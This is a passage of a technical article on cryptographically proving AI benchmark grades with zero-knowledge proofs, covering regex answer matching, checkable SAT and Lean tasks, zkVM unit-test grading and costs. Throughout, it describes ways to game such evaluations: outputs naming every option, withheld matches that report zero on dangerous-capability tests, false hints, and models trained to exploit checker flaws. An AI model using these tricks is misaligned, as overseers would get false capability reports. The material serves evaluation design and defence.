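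With a less suitable system, the grading could take as much computation as the inference. Reef took 5.9 seconds on a 16-core server to prove a match on a 1,000-character email. At that rate, 4 million characters would take 6.6 hours. This is probably an overestimate, because each proof has some fixed overhead that doesn't grow with length, and the email's pattern was large, with 116,751 transitions in its table.

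Putting the grader inside the inference proof may take the least computation. Provers for language models often use lookups for the model's nonlinear functions, and a model of this size applies those functions to roughly a million values per token. Adding four million lookups for the grader would therefore take about as much work as proving a few more tokens.

The circuit has a fixed size, so it must be large enough for the longest output that the rules allow. If the limit is 8,000 bytes, the circuit must check 8 million transitions, even if most outputs are only 4,000 bytes long. The parties can reduce this to 100,000 transitions by, for example, requiring the answer to appear in the last 100 bytes.

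### Outputs that name several answers

Even if the statement fixes which part of an output to grade, that part may name several answers, as in "Answer: A. No, I misread the question. Answer: B." If the proof only has to show that the output contains a match for `Answer: [A-D]`, the prover can choose whichever match agrees with the reference answer. A model that lists all four options in this format would then pass every question with a valid proof.

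Many text-matching circuits were designed to show only that a pattern occurs. zkSecurity's *Audit of zk-email* (2024) describes an early circuit of this kind, in which the output bit becomes 1 if the automaton reaches its accepting state at any byte. An output of 1 therefore shows that the pattern matched at least once, but not whether it matched again.

Londhe and colleagues try to exclude the problem with a property they call *linkability*, which means that nobody should be able to extract two different results from one email with the same pattern. Their proof treats extraction as a function with a single result for each message. But the relation they state for the circuit only requires a valid path through the automaton over some stretch of the text. The function and the relation agree when a pattern can match in only one way, as a well-designed pattern for an email header does, but they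 differ when an output names two options.

Structured outputs have the same weakness. A model that answers in JSON, a text format with named fields, might include the field "answer" twice. *zkLogin* (2024) extracts fields from JSON login tokens in a circuit. Encoding the full grammar would be very inefficient, so it parses only the parts it needs, which still takes about 235,000 constraints, a fifth of the total. Londhe and colleagues argue that checking every transition of a strict pattern prevents the confusion over duplicate fields that affects such selective parsing.

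The grading rule therefore has to say which match counts, and the circuit has to enforce it. To enforce a last-match rule, the circuit can keep a running value $L_i$, the most recent option letter, starting from $L_0=0$. The lookup table gets an extra column $m_i$, which is 1 if the transition completes a match and 0 otherwise. After each byte, the circuit requires

$$m_i\,(b_i-L_i)=L_{i+1}-L_i.$$

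If $m_i=1$, $L$ becomes the letter just read, and if $m_i=0$, $L$ stays the same. At the end of the output, the circuit compares $L$ with the reference answer. The output and the public table determine every state and every value of $L$, so the prover has no choice at any point. The method also works with secret reference answers, because the same table is used for all 1,000 questions. Using a separate automaton for each correct letter would reveal the answers.

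A first-match rule needs one more bit, which records whether a match has occurred and blocks later updates. The parties could also fail any output that names two different options. These rules can give quite different scores for a model that often corrects itself, so the parties have to choose one before the run.

If a system proves a match at a position the prover chooses, the prover can add a second proof that no match occurs after that position. This weakens Reef's main advantage, which is that it saves work by skipping text the pattern ignores. To prove `a.*b`, an "a" followed at any distance by a "b", Reef examines two characters, however long the document is. But the prover has to go through all the remaining text to show that no later "Answer:" occurs.

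The pattern can also be too loose. `Answer: [A-D]` matches the start of "Answer: Cannot be determined" and extracts C. The pattern should not allow another letter immediately after the choice.

A circuit can also settle which match counts by accepting an answer only at the very start or end of the output. It then needs a boundary marker that cannot occur in the text. Auditors at Matter Labs found a circuit that broke this rule, described in the bug-tracker entry *ZK Email*. The compiler put byte 255 in front of each email to mark the start, but the email could also contain byte 255. An attacker could put that byte in the subject line, followed by "from:" and a victim's address, and the circuit would extract the victim as the sender. The auditors sent an email containing the byte through Gmail, with a valid signature.

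The developers fixed the bug by requiring every input byte to be below 255. In an evaluation, an output containing byte 255 would then have no valid proof and so no grade. Using 256 as the marker avoids this, as long as the circuit checks that the text contains only values from 0 to 255.

### Proving a fail

If the prover only has to show that a match exists, it can withhold a match and receive a failing grade. This does little harm on a mathematics test, because the developer wants a high score and the reader can treat the proved total as a lower bound. On a test of dangerous capabilities, however, a developer could withhold every match and report a score of 0. Each failing grade on such a test therefore needs a proof of *non-match*, which shows that the output contains no qualifying answer.

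A deterministic automaton provides this without extra work. Each text has exactly one path through it, so if the path ends outside an accepting state, the text doesn't match. Similarly, if no option letter appears, the running value $L$ is still 0 at the end, so it doesn't equal any reference answer.

Londhe and colleagues use a *nondeterministic* automaton, in which a state and a byte may allow several next states. A text matches if any path ends in an accepting state. One failed path doesn't prove that a text doesn't match, because another path might succeed, and their relation covers only successful paths. Converting the automaton to a deterministic one solves this but can increase the number of states exponentially, although automata for simple patterns, such as a letter or a short number, stay small.

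Reef can prove non-matches directly, in about the same time as matches. For a pattern that tests password strength, Angel and colleagues measured 2.6 seconds for a match and 3.0 for a non-match. Developers using a general pattern compiler should test its support for non-matches separately, because zkSecurity found a fault in the operator for complements (patterns that match whatever another pattern does not). The email circuit never used that operator.

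### Systems for proving text matches

The direct method writes every transition of the automaton as an equation and applies all of them to each character, so the circuit quickly becomes too large. On a 415-character email, circuits of this type took over an hour to prove, while Reef took 3.5 seconds. Reef is faster because it uses skipping, lookups, and a recursive proof system that handles a few steps at a time, which also kept its memory use to about 5 GB. Verification took less than a second in every test. On a DNA sequence of 32 million characters, Reef proved a match in 26 seconds and a non-match in 14, because the pattern specified where to look. Reef performs worst when the pattern closely resembles the document, since there is little to skip.

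*Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Kolesar, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveys Reef and three related systems. Zombie proves that hidden network packets comply with public rules. ZK-regex also has a two-party mode, in which one party holds the text and the other holds the pattern. This mode fits an evaluation in which the developer's outputs are secret and the test owner's patterns contain the answers. The third system, zkreg, was introduced in *Efficient Zero Knowledge for Regular Language* (Raymond, Evers and colleagues, 2024) and proves that a secret string with a given hash belongs to a specified language.

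| System | Circuit size grows with | Limit for grading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Length × states × alphabet | Too large for long outputs |
| Zombie | Length × states | Expensive for large patterns |
| ZK-regex | Length × states | No proofs of non-match |
| zkreg | Length + states | Searches only for fixed strings |
| Reef | Mainly the characters it cannot skip | Saves little if it must read the whole output |
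| Londhe and colleagues | Length of the matched text | No proofs of non-match |

Angel and colleagues expect Zombie to do better than Reef on small documents and on documents that closely match the pattern, but they had not compared the two experimentally. Londhe and colleagues tested 15 patterns on inputs of 64 to 512 bytes. With lookups, proving took between 0.28 and 0.59 seconds at 64 bytes, two to six times faster than with their project's earlier deterministic circuits. Their gate counts were identical at 64 and 512 bytes, so the benchmark does not show how many gates each further byte would add in a 4,000-byte output. Their figure of 14.5 gates per lookup is a better guide for estimating that.

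Kolesar and colleagues' system, Crêpe, proves that two secret patterns accept exactly the same strings. A test owner who rewrites a secret grading pattern to make it faster could use this to show that no grade will change. In a sample of 301 equivalence proofs, weighted towards large ones, the median check took 3.1 seconds and 84% took 15 seconds or less. Most of the patterns used an alphabet of only two characters, so real grading patterns could take longer. Crêpe can also prove that a string matches a pattern, by showing that adding the string as an alternative doesn't change which strings the pattern accepts, but the specialised systems do this more efficiently. Crêpe is also interactive, so proving a published score would require a verifier to take part in the proof.

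### Correct answers that rule-based graders reject

A valid proof shows that the grader ran as specified, so any mistakes in the grader's rules carry over into the proven grades. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such mistakes occur in mathematics. They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and collected two model responses to each question, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the reference answer or not. On 1,000 examples that people also labelled, GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement).

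The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based graders on the responses of one strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that the graders passed were correct. But the graders passed only 86% of the correct answers on average, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. In a separate test on general science questions, one of the graders passed only 47% of the correct answers. Such graders typically fail to match equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or the angles 0.5π and 90°. *TinyV* (2025) found that the most common causes of this kind of error were differences in language, formatting and notation.

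If a model answers 700 of the 1,000 questions correctly and the grader recognises 86% of correct answers, the proved score will be about 602. Huang and colleagues found that the recognition rate falls as models get stronger, partly because only the stronger models solve the questions with complicated answers, so readers can't correct every model's score by the same rate. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gets 800 questions right and the grader recognises 80% of them, while another gets 700 right and the grader recognises 95%. The first scores 640 and the second 665. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the same errors make a model look safer than it is.

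The evaluation's designers can prevent many of these errors by specifying the answer's format and units in the question and by committing to several acceptable forms. For some tasks, a grader can avoid comparing text, for example by substituting a proposed solution into an equation. Model-based graders make different errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language-model grader had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on 500 mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by using a language model to grade only the answers that the rules rejected. The share of correct answers that were recognised rose by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of the passes were still correct. In a proved evaluation, the developer would then have to prove the language model's verdict only for outputs that failed the text match.

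## Using tasks whose answers can be checked directly

Suppose a question asks for five different positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to 1. One answer is 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20, and another is 2, 4, 10, 12 and 15. If a grader compares text with a single stored answer, it would fail a model that found the other one. Adding up the reciprocals instead lets the grader accept both without a reference answer.

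A test designer can therefore change the task instead of the grader by choosing problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *MathConstruct* is a benchmark of such problems in mathematics, each with a program that checks whether a proposed construction meets the problem's conditions. *BeyondBench* generates new problems for each test. Each of its 44 tasks has more than $10^{15}$ possible problems, and the hardest tasks include NP-complete ones, for which no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

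If these tasks use public problems and no reference answers, only the developer has anything to keep secret. It can then prove the grades alone, without a handover or a joint proof, and the reader doesn't have to trust anyone's answer key.

### Public problems with private answers

*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies this idea to a benchmark designed to prevent *contamination*, the leak of test questions and answers into training data, without hiding the whole test. If organisers hide everything, the public has to trust them to validate the problems, run the evaluation and check the answers. *P4Bench* publishes the problems and keeps only the answers private. Each model provider submits a zk-SNARK (a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover) showing that its answers are correct. In experiments with frontier models, the benchmark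 distinguished stronger models from weaker ones, and Zhao and colleagues found it practical to generate and check the proofs.

The benchmark has two kinds of problem. In *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT), the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula comes out true. The formula consists of *clauses*, and each clause needs at least one of its conditions to hold. Here is an example with three clauses:

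$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_3)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not } x_2 \text{ or not } x_3).$$

With 1 for true and 0 for false, a circuit can check an answer with one equation per clause:

$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2)=0, \qquad x_1(1-x_3)=0, \qquad x_2x_3=0.$$

Each product is zero exactly when at least one condition in the clause holds. The answers $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$ satisfy all three equations, but $(1,1,1)$ fails because $x_2x_3=1$. A valid proof shows that the prover knows one of the two correct answers, without revealing which.

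These equations can prove only a pass. To produce a grade of either 0 or 1, the circuit can add the three products, which gives the number of false clauses, and test whether the sum is zero. It must then also require every variable to be 0 or 1. Otherwise, a prover could choose other field elements that make nonzero products sum to zero.

Checking the answers takes very little computation compared with the inference. Random problems with three conditions per clause are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, so a hard problem with 100 variables has about 430 clauses. Checking each clause takes two multiplications. If the formulas are written directly into the circuit, 1,000 such problems need about 860,000 multiplications, close to the million constraints that Ozdemir and Boneh priced at half a cent.

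The second kind of problem is the *discrete logarithm*. Given a prime $p$ and two numbers $g$ and $h$, the solver must find a whole number $x$ such that $g^x$ leaves remainder $h$ when divided by $p$. For $p=23$, $g=5$ and $h=8$, the answer is 6. The checker can confirm this by repeated squaring. Modulo 23, $5^2$ is 2 and $5^4$ is 4, so $5^6$ is $4\times 2=8$. Checking an $n$-bit exponent takes at most about $2n$ multiplications, but finding it is infeasible with known methods on ordinary computers if the prime is large enough.

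A SAT test should include only formulas that have a solution, because a claim that none exists is much harder to check. To prove such a claim, the prover needs a *refutation*, a long series of deductions that ends in a contradiction. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, tried to prove 510 refutations of formulas from a 2002 solver competition in zero knowledge. Their improved method succeeded on 357, with limits of 32 GB of memory and 25,000 seconds for each, compared with 220 for the earlier method. A test designer can avoid such proofs by choosing a solution and then generating clauses that it satisfies.

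### Knowing an answer without the model having found it

Keeping answers private helps against contamination only if outsiders can't work them out. Karthikeyan and colleagues note that ordinary SAT solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables, so a formula that a language model can solve in 1,000 tokens of reasoning is usually easy for a solver. Anyone could solve the public problems this way and add the answers to a training set. To guard against this, the developer commits to the weights before the test's owner generates new problems, as described earlier.

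A developer with a SAT solver has an even easier way to cheat, since it can skip the model altogether. For a problem $x$ and a checking procedure $V$, a proof that an answer is correct establishes only that

$$\text{there exists } a \text{ such that } V(x,a)=1.$$

The answer $a$ could have come from the model, a solver, an employee or a rival's model, or from the model's thousandth attempt. To support a claim about the candidate model, the proof must also include the earlier relations that tie an output $y$ to the committed weights, and show that the answer came from that output:

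$$a=E(y), \quad V(x,a)=1.$$

Here $E$ is the rule that extracts the final answer from the output. It must be defined as carefully as in text matching, since an output may list several candidate solutions. Inference proofs such as *NanoZK* (2026) prove that the output came from the weights.

Proving that the model produced the answers brings back most of the proving time, since a million tokens of inference take hours to prove, however simple the grading is. The circuits Zhao and colleagues describe cover only the checking of answers, which partly explains why their proofs are practical. Without a proof of inference, a leaderboard of such results ranks providers by the problems they can solve, and readers have to trust them that their models produced the answers.

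A provider could also copy a rival's published proof and submit it as its own. The statement should therefore include the commitment to the provider's model as a public input, so the proof fails if someone presents it with a different commitment.

For some claims, it doesn't matter who found the answer. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had designs for quantum computations that could break the cryptography protecting many cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that the company wanted others to be able to verify the threat without receiving instructions for an attack. The proof only had to show that the designs existed and met the stated size limits.

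The reliability of that proof also depended on the checking program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used flaws in the program to produce a valid proof that it had a better design, even though it had no such design. For example, the program did not check that an operation's output was separate from its inputs, so it accepted operations that a quantum computer cannot perform. Google fixed the program, and the flaws did not affect its scientific claims. In an evaluation, a checker likewise has to reject every wrong answer that a dishonest prover could devise, including ones no honest model would write. Proving that the answer came from a committed model makes such an attack harder, but a developer who knew of a flaw could still train the model to exploit it.

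### Running a proof checker on a secret proof

SAT and discrete-logarithm problems are a narrow test of reasoning. Formal proofs extend the same approach to most of mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in enough detail for a program to check every step. Lean treats a theorem $T$ as a type and a proof $p$ as a program of that type, so checking the proof means checking the program's type. The grader is then a single condition:

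$$\text{there exists } p \text{ such that } \mathrm{typecheck}(T,p)=\text{true}.$$

Ordinary evaluations already grade answers by checking them directly. Epoch AI reports results from ProofBench, a benchmark of advanced-undergraduate and graduate-level problems by the company Vals AI. Each problem pairs a theorem in English with a vetted Lean version, and a model passes if the Lean checker accepts its proof, with no partial credit.

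Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first zk-SNARK for Lean proofs. The proof stays secret, and the verifier learns little beyond the fact that the theorem is true. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, zkPi succeeded on 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library, but only 14.1% of those in mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. If all 1,000 answers in the running example were proofs that zkPi could handle within this limit, grading them one at a time would take up to 75 hours.

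zkPi relies on circuits designed by hand for part of Lean's type system. It leaves out quotient types, for example, which mathematicians use to treat different values as equal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, tested two alternatives. For microLean, they wrote a small checker for a simplified language in Lurk, a programming language designed for zk-SNARKs. For macroLean, they took an existing checker for the full Lean language and ran it in a zkVM. They tried both on three very simple theorems:

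| Theorem | Lean, no cryptography | microLean | macroLean, not zero-knowledge | macroLean, zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple negation implies single negation | 1.2 ms | 3.4 s | 12 s | 909 s |
| $n+0=0+n$ | 2.3 ms | 17 s | 105 s | 1,144 s |
| $n+m=m+n$ | 2.6 ms | 67 s | 120 s | 957 s |

The first column of times is for checking the theorem directly, and the others are for generating a cryptographic proof. microLean was faster but failed on harder theorems. Lurk repeatedly crashed or ran out of memory, and even a redesigned checker could not produce a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The only problem Wang and colleagues had with macroLean on larger theorems was its speed. macroLean's zero-knowledge proofs were about 4 KB and took 0.3 seconds to verify.

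The last step, which converts the zkVM's own proof into a short zero-knowledge one, took most of macroLean's 15 to 19 minutes. This step uses a fixed circuit of 27.6 million constraints, so the time it takes doesn't grow with the theorem. A developer with 1,000 Lean proofs could save time by checking them all in one run and converting the result once. At 120 seconds each, that would take about 33 hours, compared with about 11 days for 1,000 separate zero-knowledge proofs. But benchmark proofs are usually far longer than a proof that addition is commutative, so the real figure would be higher.

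zkPi is hard to compare with other systems because, as Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026) caution in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, published benchmarks often use different workloads, proof modes and hardware. Other projects reduce the work by changing the checker. In *ZKSMT*, Luick, Kolesar and colleagues designed a virtual machine for checking proofs in a kind of logic common in software verification. Pi Squared's *Math Proof Checker* uses Metamath, a formal language so simple that many of its checkers are only a few hundred lines long. According to Reservoir's *Ix* page, the Ix platform can compress the checking of any Lean program into a certificate of about 1 KB that takes under 100 milliseconds to verify. However, verification is already fast in macroLean, and the harder problem is the time needed to generate the proof.

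The statement must also specify more than the theorem's name. A prover might have a proof of one theorem and claim to have proved another, so macroLean's public values include a fingerprint of the theorem and a hash of the checker's whole input. The input needs a random string added before hashing, as any short secret does. The evaluation must also specify the definitions that the theorem uses and the axioms that a proof may assume. Otherwise, a model could redefine "prime" or declare the theorem itself as an axiom.

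The choice of checker also matters, because a buggy checker could accept a false theorem. Lean Kernel Arena runs Lean checkers on collections of valid and invalid proofs, and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. The agreed grader should therefore specify the checker's version.

As with SAT, an accepted proof doesn't show that the candidate model wrote it. Tools make authorship harder to prove. On ProofBench, models can search mathlib and run code over as many as 40 turns. A proof of inference shows what the model wrote given the text it received, but not where that text came from. A developer could insert a finished proof as a fake search result, and the model would only have to copy it. The cryptographic proof must therefore also cover the tools' results, or the evaluation must do without tools.

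### Questions that no checker can settle

A Lean checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended question. For instance, Lean defines $1/0$ as 0, so the claim that $1/x$ is never 0 is false in Lean unless the statement excludes $x=0$. Without that exclusion, a model would fail to prove a claim that is true in ordinary mathematics. If the statement contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows, so a model can pass a hard question with a two-line proof.

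People still have to look for such errors. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) pointed out that someone must still read each formal statement and decide whether it expresses the right question. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using an AI model to write Lean proofs about the company's own cryptography. The proofs needed little human involvement, because an incorrect one fails the check, but reviewers still compared the Lean statements with the English ones. In an evaluation, the test's owner should publish the formal statements, or have outsiders vet them, before the run. If the model writes the formal statement itself, it can choose an easier theorem.

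Many questions have no formal version. No short calculation can decide whether an essay is persuasive, whether medical advice suits the patient, or whether a reply would help someone cause harm. A checker could confirm a calculation or a quotation within such an answer, but the rest would still need judgement. If a developer replaced these questions with SAT problems, the grades would be easy to prove, but the score would measure a different ability.

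## Proving unit-test grades in a zero-knowledge virtual machine

When a question asks for a program, many different answers can be correct, but a grader can check each one by running it. Unit tests call the program with chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose each of the 1,000 questions asks for a short Python function and has ten tests. An ordinary computer would grade all the answers in minutes.

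These grades are harder to prove when the programs are secret. South and colleagues noted that a circuit would then have to cover any loop, function call or error the model might write. A zkVM avoids this problem by using one circuit that describes a processor, so any program the processor can run is data for that circuit.

### How a zkVM proves a run

The user writes an ordinary program, often in Rust, and a standard compiler turns it into machine code. Most zkVMs run code for RISC-V, an open instruction set that real processors also use. The executor runs the code one instruction at a time and records the machine's state at each step. This record, the *execution trace*, is part of the prover's witness. The zkVM's designers have already written the equations that every valid trace must satisfy, and they are the same for every program.

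Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, illustrate this with three instructions. Slightly simplified, the main table of the trace looks like this:

| Clock | Program counter | Instruction | Values read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Store 3 at address −4 | none | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | Store 1 at address −8 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | Add the values at −4 and −8, store at −12 | 3 and 1 | 4 |

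The equations require the clock to go up by 1 from each row to the next and the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, to go up by 4, except at jumps, which have their own rule. A lookup checks that each instruction appears in the program at that address. For the third row, another lookup finds the values 3, 1 and 4 in a table of additions, where every row must satisfy $a+b=c$. The circuit also checks that each read from memory returns the value last written to that address. If the designers forgot to tie the result to the two values read, a trace with the result 7 would also pass, and the prover could choose it.

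Simple operations take more equations than this suggests, because the processor's numbers have 32 bits and wrap round at $2^{32}$, while the proof works modulo a prime. The circuit therefore splits each number into bytes and adds them with carries:

$$a_0+b_0=c_0+256\,k_0,\qquad a_1+b_1+k_0=c_1+256\,k_1,$$

and so on for the other two bytes. Lookups confirm that each $c$ lies between 0 and 255, and each carry $k$ must be 0 or 1.

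Long runs don't fit into one proof, so the zkVM cuts the trace into segments and proves each one. Succinct's *What is a zkVM?* explains that the company's zkVM, SP1, then combines these proofs by *recursion*. SP1 generates a further proof that the earlier ones are valid, so the verifier checks only the final proof.

To check a proof, the verifier needs a *verification key*, a short value derived from the compiled program. Sigma Prime's *SP1 and zkVMs*, a guide for security auditors, explains that changing the program changes the key, so a proof made with one program fails against another program's key. The guide also distinguishes the *guest*, the program whose execution the zkVM proves, from the *host*, the ordinary software around it. The prover controls the host, so the guest must treat everything it reads from the host as possibly false.

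The number of cycles largely determines how long a proof takes. According to RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide*, most instructions take one cycle in its zkVM, and division takes two. Each basic floating-point operation takes 60 to 140 cycles because the zkVM has no instructions for floating-point arithmetic and has to emulate it in software. The first use of each 1 kB page of memory in a segment also adds about 1,130 cycles on average, because the guest has to check the page against a hash.

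### What the grading program contains

The guest needs the hidden submission, the tests and a *runner*, which feeds the test inputs to the submission and checks the results. It publishes only the total and the commitments that identify the outputs and the tests. If $c_i=E(y_i)$ is the code extracted from output $y_i$, and question $i$ has $m$ tests with inputs $t_{ij}$ and expected results $e_{ij}$, then the grade is

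$$g_i=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big[\mathrm{Run}(c_i,t_{ij},L)=e_{ij}\big].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise, so one failed test makes the grade 0. $L$ limits how long the code may run. If the code crashes or reaches the limit, $\mathrm{Run}$ returns a special value that never equals an expected result.

RISC-V processors don't run Python directly, so the guest must include a Python interpreter, a program that reads Python code and carries it out. The zkVM proves every instruction the interpreter executes. To add two numbers, the interpreter has to decode the operation, find both values, check their types and create an object for the result. This can take hundreds of cycles, while a compiled program needs only one. The interpreter also has to start up and load its built-in modules before it runs the first line of the submission.

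EQTY Lab's *PyZero* shows that the approach works. It compiles a version of RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, to RISC-V and runs it in RISC Zero's zkVM. The user can hide selected lines of the script. The tool dates from early 2024, so an evaluation would need a newer build. Talk Python's *Monty* (2026) describes a newer Python interpreter, also written in Rust, that Samuel Colvin designed to run code written by language models. The interpreter starts in microseconds and can save its entire state, which could reduce the computation needed for startup, but someone would first have to adapt it to a zkVM.

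An interpreter also avoids a problem with compiled languages. If the model wrote Rust and the developer compiled each submission into its own guest, there would be 1,000 verification keys, and a reader could not tell whether each key came from the text the model wrote. To prove that they did, the developer would also have to run the compiler inside the zkVM. PyZero uses the same guest for every script, so one key covers all 1,000 submissions, and the guest reads and hashes each submission as text.

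RustPython is not the standard Python interpreter, and it does not run packages that depend on compiled C code, such as NumPy. The test's owner should therefore run the reference solutions on the agreed interpreter when deciding which tasks to drop.

### The grading procedure

The parties can grade the submissions as follows:

1. They publish the guest's source code, the build instructions, and the versions of the compiler, interpreter and zkVM. The reader rebuilds the guest and derives the verification key.
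2. The owner of the test publishes the test inputs and expected results, or commits to them.
3. The guest reads each output, recomputes its commitment, and stops with an error if the result differs from the commitment in the inference proof.
4. It extracts the code by the agreed rule, for example the last code block in the output.
5. It runs the code on every test input, under fixed limits on operations and memory.
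6. It records a pass if every result matches, and a fail in all other cases.
7. After the last submission, it publishes the total.

Step 3 prevents a developer from grading a program that a person wrote. RISC Zero has built-in support for the hash function SHA-256 and takes 68 cycles to hash each 64-byte block, so hashing a 4,000-byte output and its random string takes about 4,400 cycles. If the inference proof uses another hash function, the guest has to compute that one instead, which may be much slower.

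The result must also be the same on every run. A guest has no operating system, so it cannot open a network connection, read files or read the clock. A submission that tries any of these should get an ordinary Python error. The parties must fix the seed for random numbers in advance. zkSecurity's *zkVM Security* points out that randomness can also enter through hash tables, which many languages randomise to protect against attacks. In Python, this can change the order in which a program prints the members of a set, so a submission could pass on one run and fail on the next. The parties should fix the hash seed too.

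Time limits in seconds don't work, because a zkVM's speed depends on the prover's hardware. A limit set by the host is not enough. RISC Zero's *risc0-binfmt 3.0.4* allows for an exit on reaching the host's limit, but according to a comment in the source code, the system cannot currently prove such an exit. SP1 also has a maximum cycle setting, but the host chooses it. The interpreter should therefore count operations itself and stop at the agreed limit. It should count large operations as more steps, since a single line such as `10**10**8` can otherwise run for a very long time while counting as only one or two.

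### Crashes, time-outs and false failures

Sigma Prime advises guest programs to stop with an error whenever something is wrong, because this prevents a proof of an invalid result. A grading program should do so only if the prover supplies bad data, such as an output that doesn't match its commitment. If the submission itself crashes, the guest has to record a fail and continue, because otherwise one faulty answer would leave the whole batch without a score. This is fairly easy with an interpreter, since the runner can catch a Python error as a value. The interpreter also has to stop runaway recursion and excessive memory use before they crash the guest.

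As with text matching, the developer must prove every fail on a test where it wants a low score, such as a test of whether a model can write working attacks on software. On an ordinary coding test, it can leave the fails unproved. This saves a lot of work, because a submission with an infinite loop runs until it reaches the limit and so takes the most computation to prove.

A developer may also be able to cause a failure by supplying a false hint. Guest programs often use *hints* from the host, which are values that are hard to compute but easy to check, and a false one can make a correct program stop. If the evaluation counted every such stop as a fail, the developer could make a successful attack look like a failed one. SP1's *Struct StatusCode* describes separate exit codes for this reason, 1 for an ordinary crash and 3 for an invalid hint. The reader's software should reject a proof that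 ends with code 3.

The reader also has to check that the program finished. zkSecurity reported a fault in the zkVM Jolt that let a prover submit only part of a trace with an incorrect output. If a grading program starts the total at 0 and adds the passes one by one, cutting the run short could hide successful attacks.

### What 1,000 submissions would cost

Sun (2026) reports in *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* that the zkVM OpenVM proves 19.4 million cycles a second on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. This figure comes from CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors. A cluster of 64 cards reached 964 million cycles a second.

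The announcement also allows a rough estimate of the price per card-hour. OpenVM proved a block of Ethereum transactions in 4.4 seconds on 16 cards, at an average cost of about one cent. This comes to about 70 card-seconds for one cent, or about $0.51 per card-hour. Since Sun rounds the cost to the nearest cent, the true price could be anywhere from about $0.26 to $0.77.

PyZero's developers give no cycle counts, so the figures here are assumptions. If the interpreter takes 50 million cycles to start and each test takes 5 million (10,000 Python operations at 500 cycles each), a submission with ten tests takes 100 million cycles.

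| Assumed workload for 1,000 submissions | Cycles | Time on one card | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interpreter start per submission, no time-outs | 100 billion | 1.4 hours | $0.73 |
| The same, but 50 submissions time out at 2 billion cycles | 195 billion | 2.8 hours | $1.42 |
| A new interpreter for every test, no time-outs | 550 billion | 7.9 hours | $4.02 |

On the 64-card cluster, the first workload would take under two minutes. Even if the assumed cycle counts are ten times too low, the grading would cost between $7 and $40. The 5% of submissions that time out account for about half the cycles in the second row. A test owner could reduce those cycles by setting the limit at, say, ten times what the reference solution needs.

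A developer can replace these assumptions with measurements before generating a proof. Modern zkVMs have an execution mode, described in *vApps* (2025), that runs the guest program and counts its cycles without proving anything.

The speed is less certain than the benchmark suggests. An interpreter jumps around in memory more than CoreMark does, and published speeds don't always cover the same steps. In an earlier comparison by ZKsync, its own zkVM, Airbender, proved 21.8 million cycles a second on an H100 data-centre card, but 8.5 million when the time included combining the proofs by recursion. In the same test, SP1 Turbo reached 3.45 million and RISC Zero 1.1 million before recursion. At the slowest of these speeds, the first workload would take about 25 hours. Newer versions are faster. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, reports that a preview of OpenVM 2.1 proves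 Ethereum blocks about 1.7 times as fast as version 2.0, but advises against using it in production.

When submissions are secret, a developer should also check that the final proof hides the witness. Hulek and colleagues treat the proofs of zero-knowledge virtual machines as proofs of validity, whose privacy depends on the system and how people use it. If hiding the witness requires a slow final conversion, as it did for macroLean, a developer who grades all the submissions in one batch only has to do that conversion once.

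### Why whole repositories are much harder

SWE-bench Verified grades a fix by running the software project's own tests. These tests may start other programs, create files, use several threads and load dozens of packages, some written in C. RISC Zero's zkVM has one thread and no operating system. Many zkVMs also use 32-bit addresses, which limit memory to 4 GB, although the OpenVM 2.1 preview supports a 64-bit version.

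If one project's tests take five minutes on an ordinary processor core that executes 3 billion instructions a second, they execute 900 billion instructions, more than all 1,000 small submissions combined in the table's most expensive row. One RTX 5090 would need about 13 hours to prove a single task, and 1,000 such tasks would take about 12,900 card-hours and cost $6,600.

A well-funded developer could pay that, but the estimate applies only if the tests run directly in the zkVM. The zkVM has no operating system, so someone would probably have to compile an emulator, a program that imitates a complete computer, and run Linux inside it. If we also assume that the emulator takes 10 to 100 instructions to imitate each instruction, the cost rises to between $66,000 and $660,000. The developers would also have to make threads, clocks and file systems behave identically on every run. Even then,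 some tasks couldn't be graded this way because their tests need network access.

A benchmark designer can make some of these tasks feasible to prove by extracting the changed function and a few of its tests into a small program. The score then measures how well a model repairs isolated functions rather than how well it navigates a large project.

### Submissions that change their own grade

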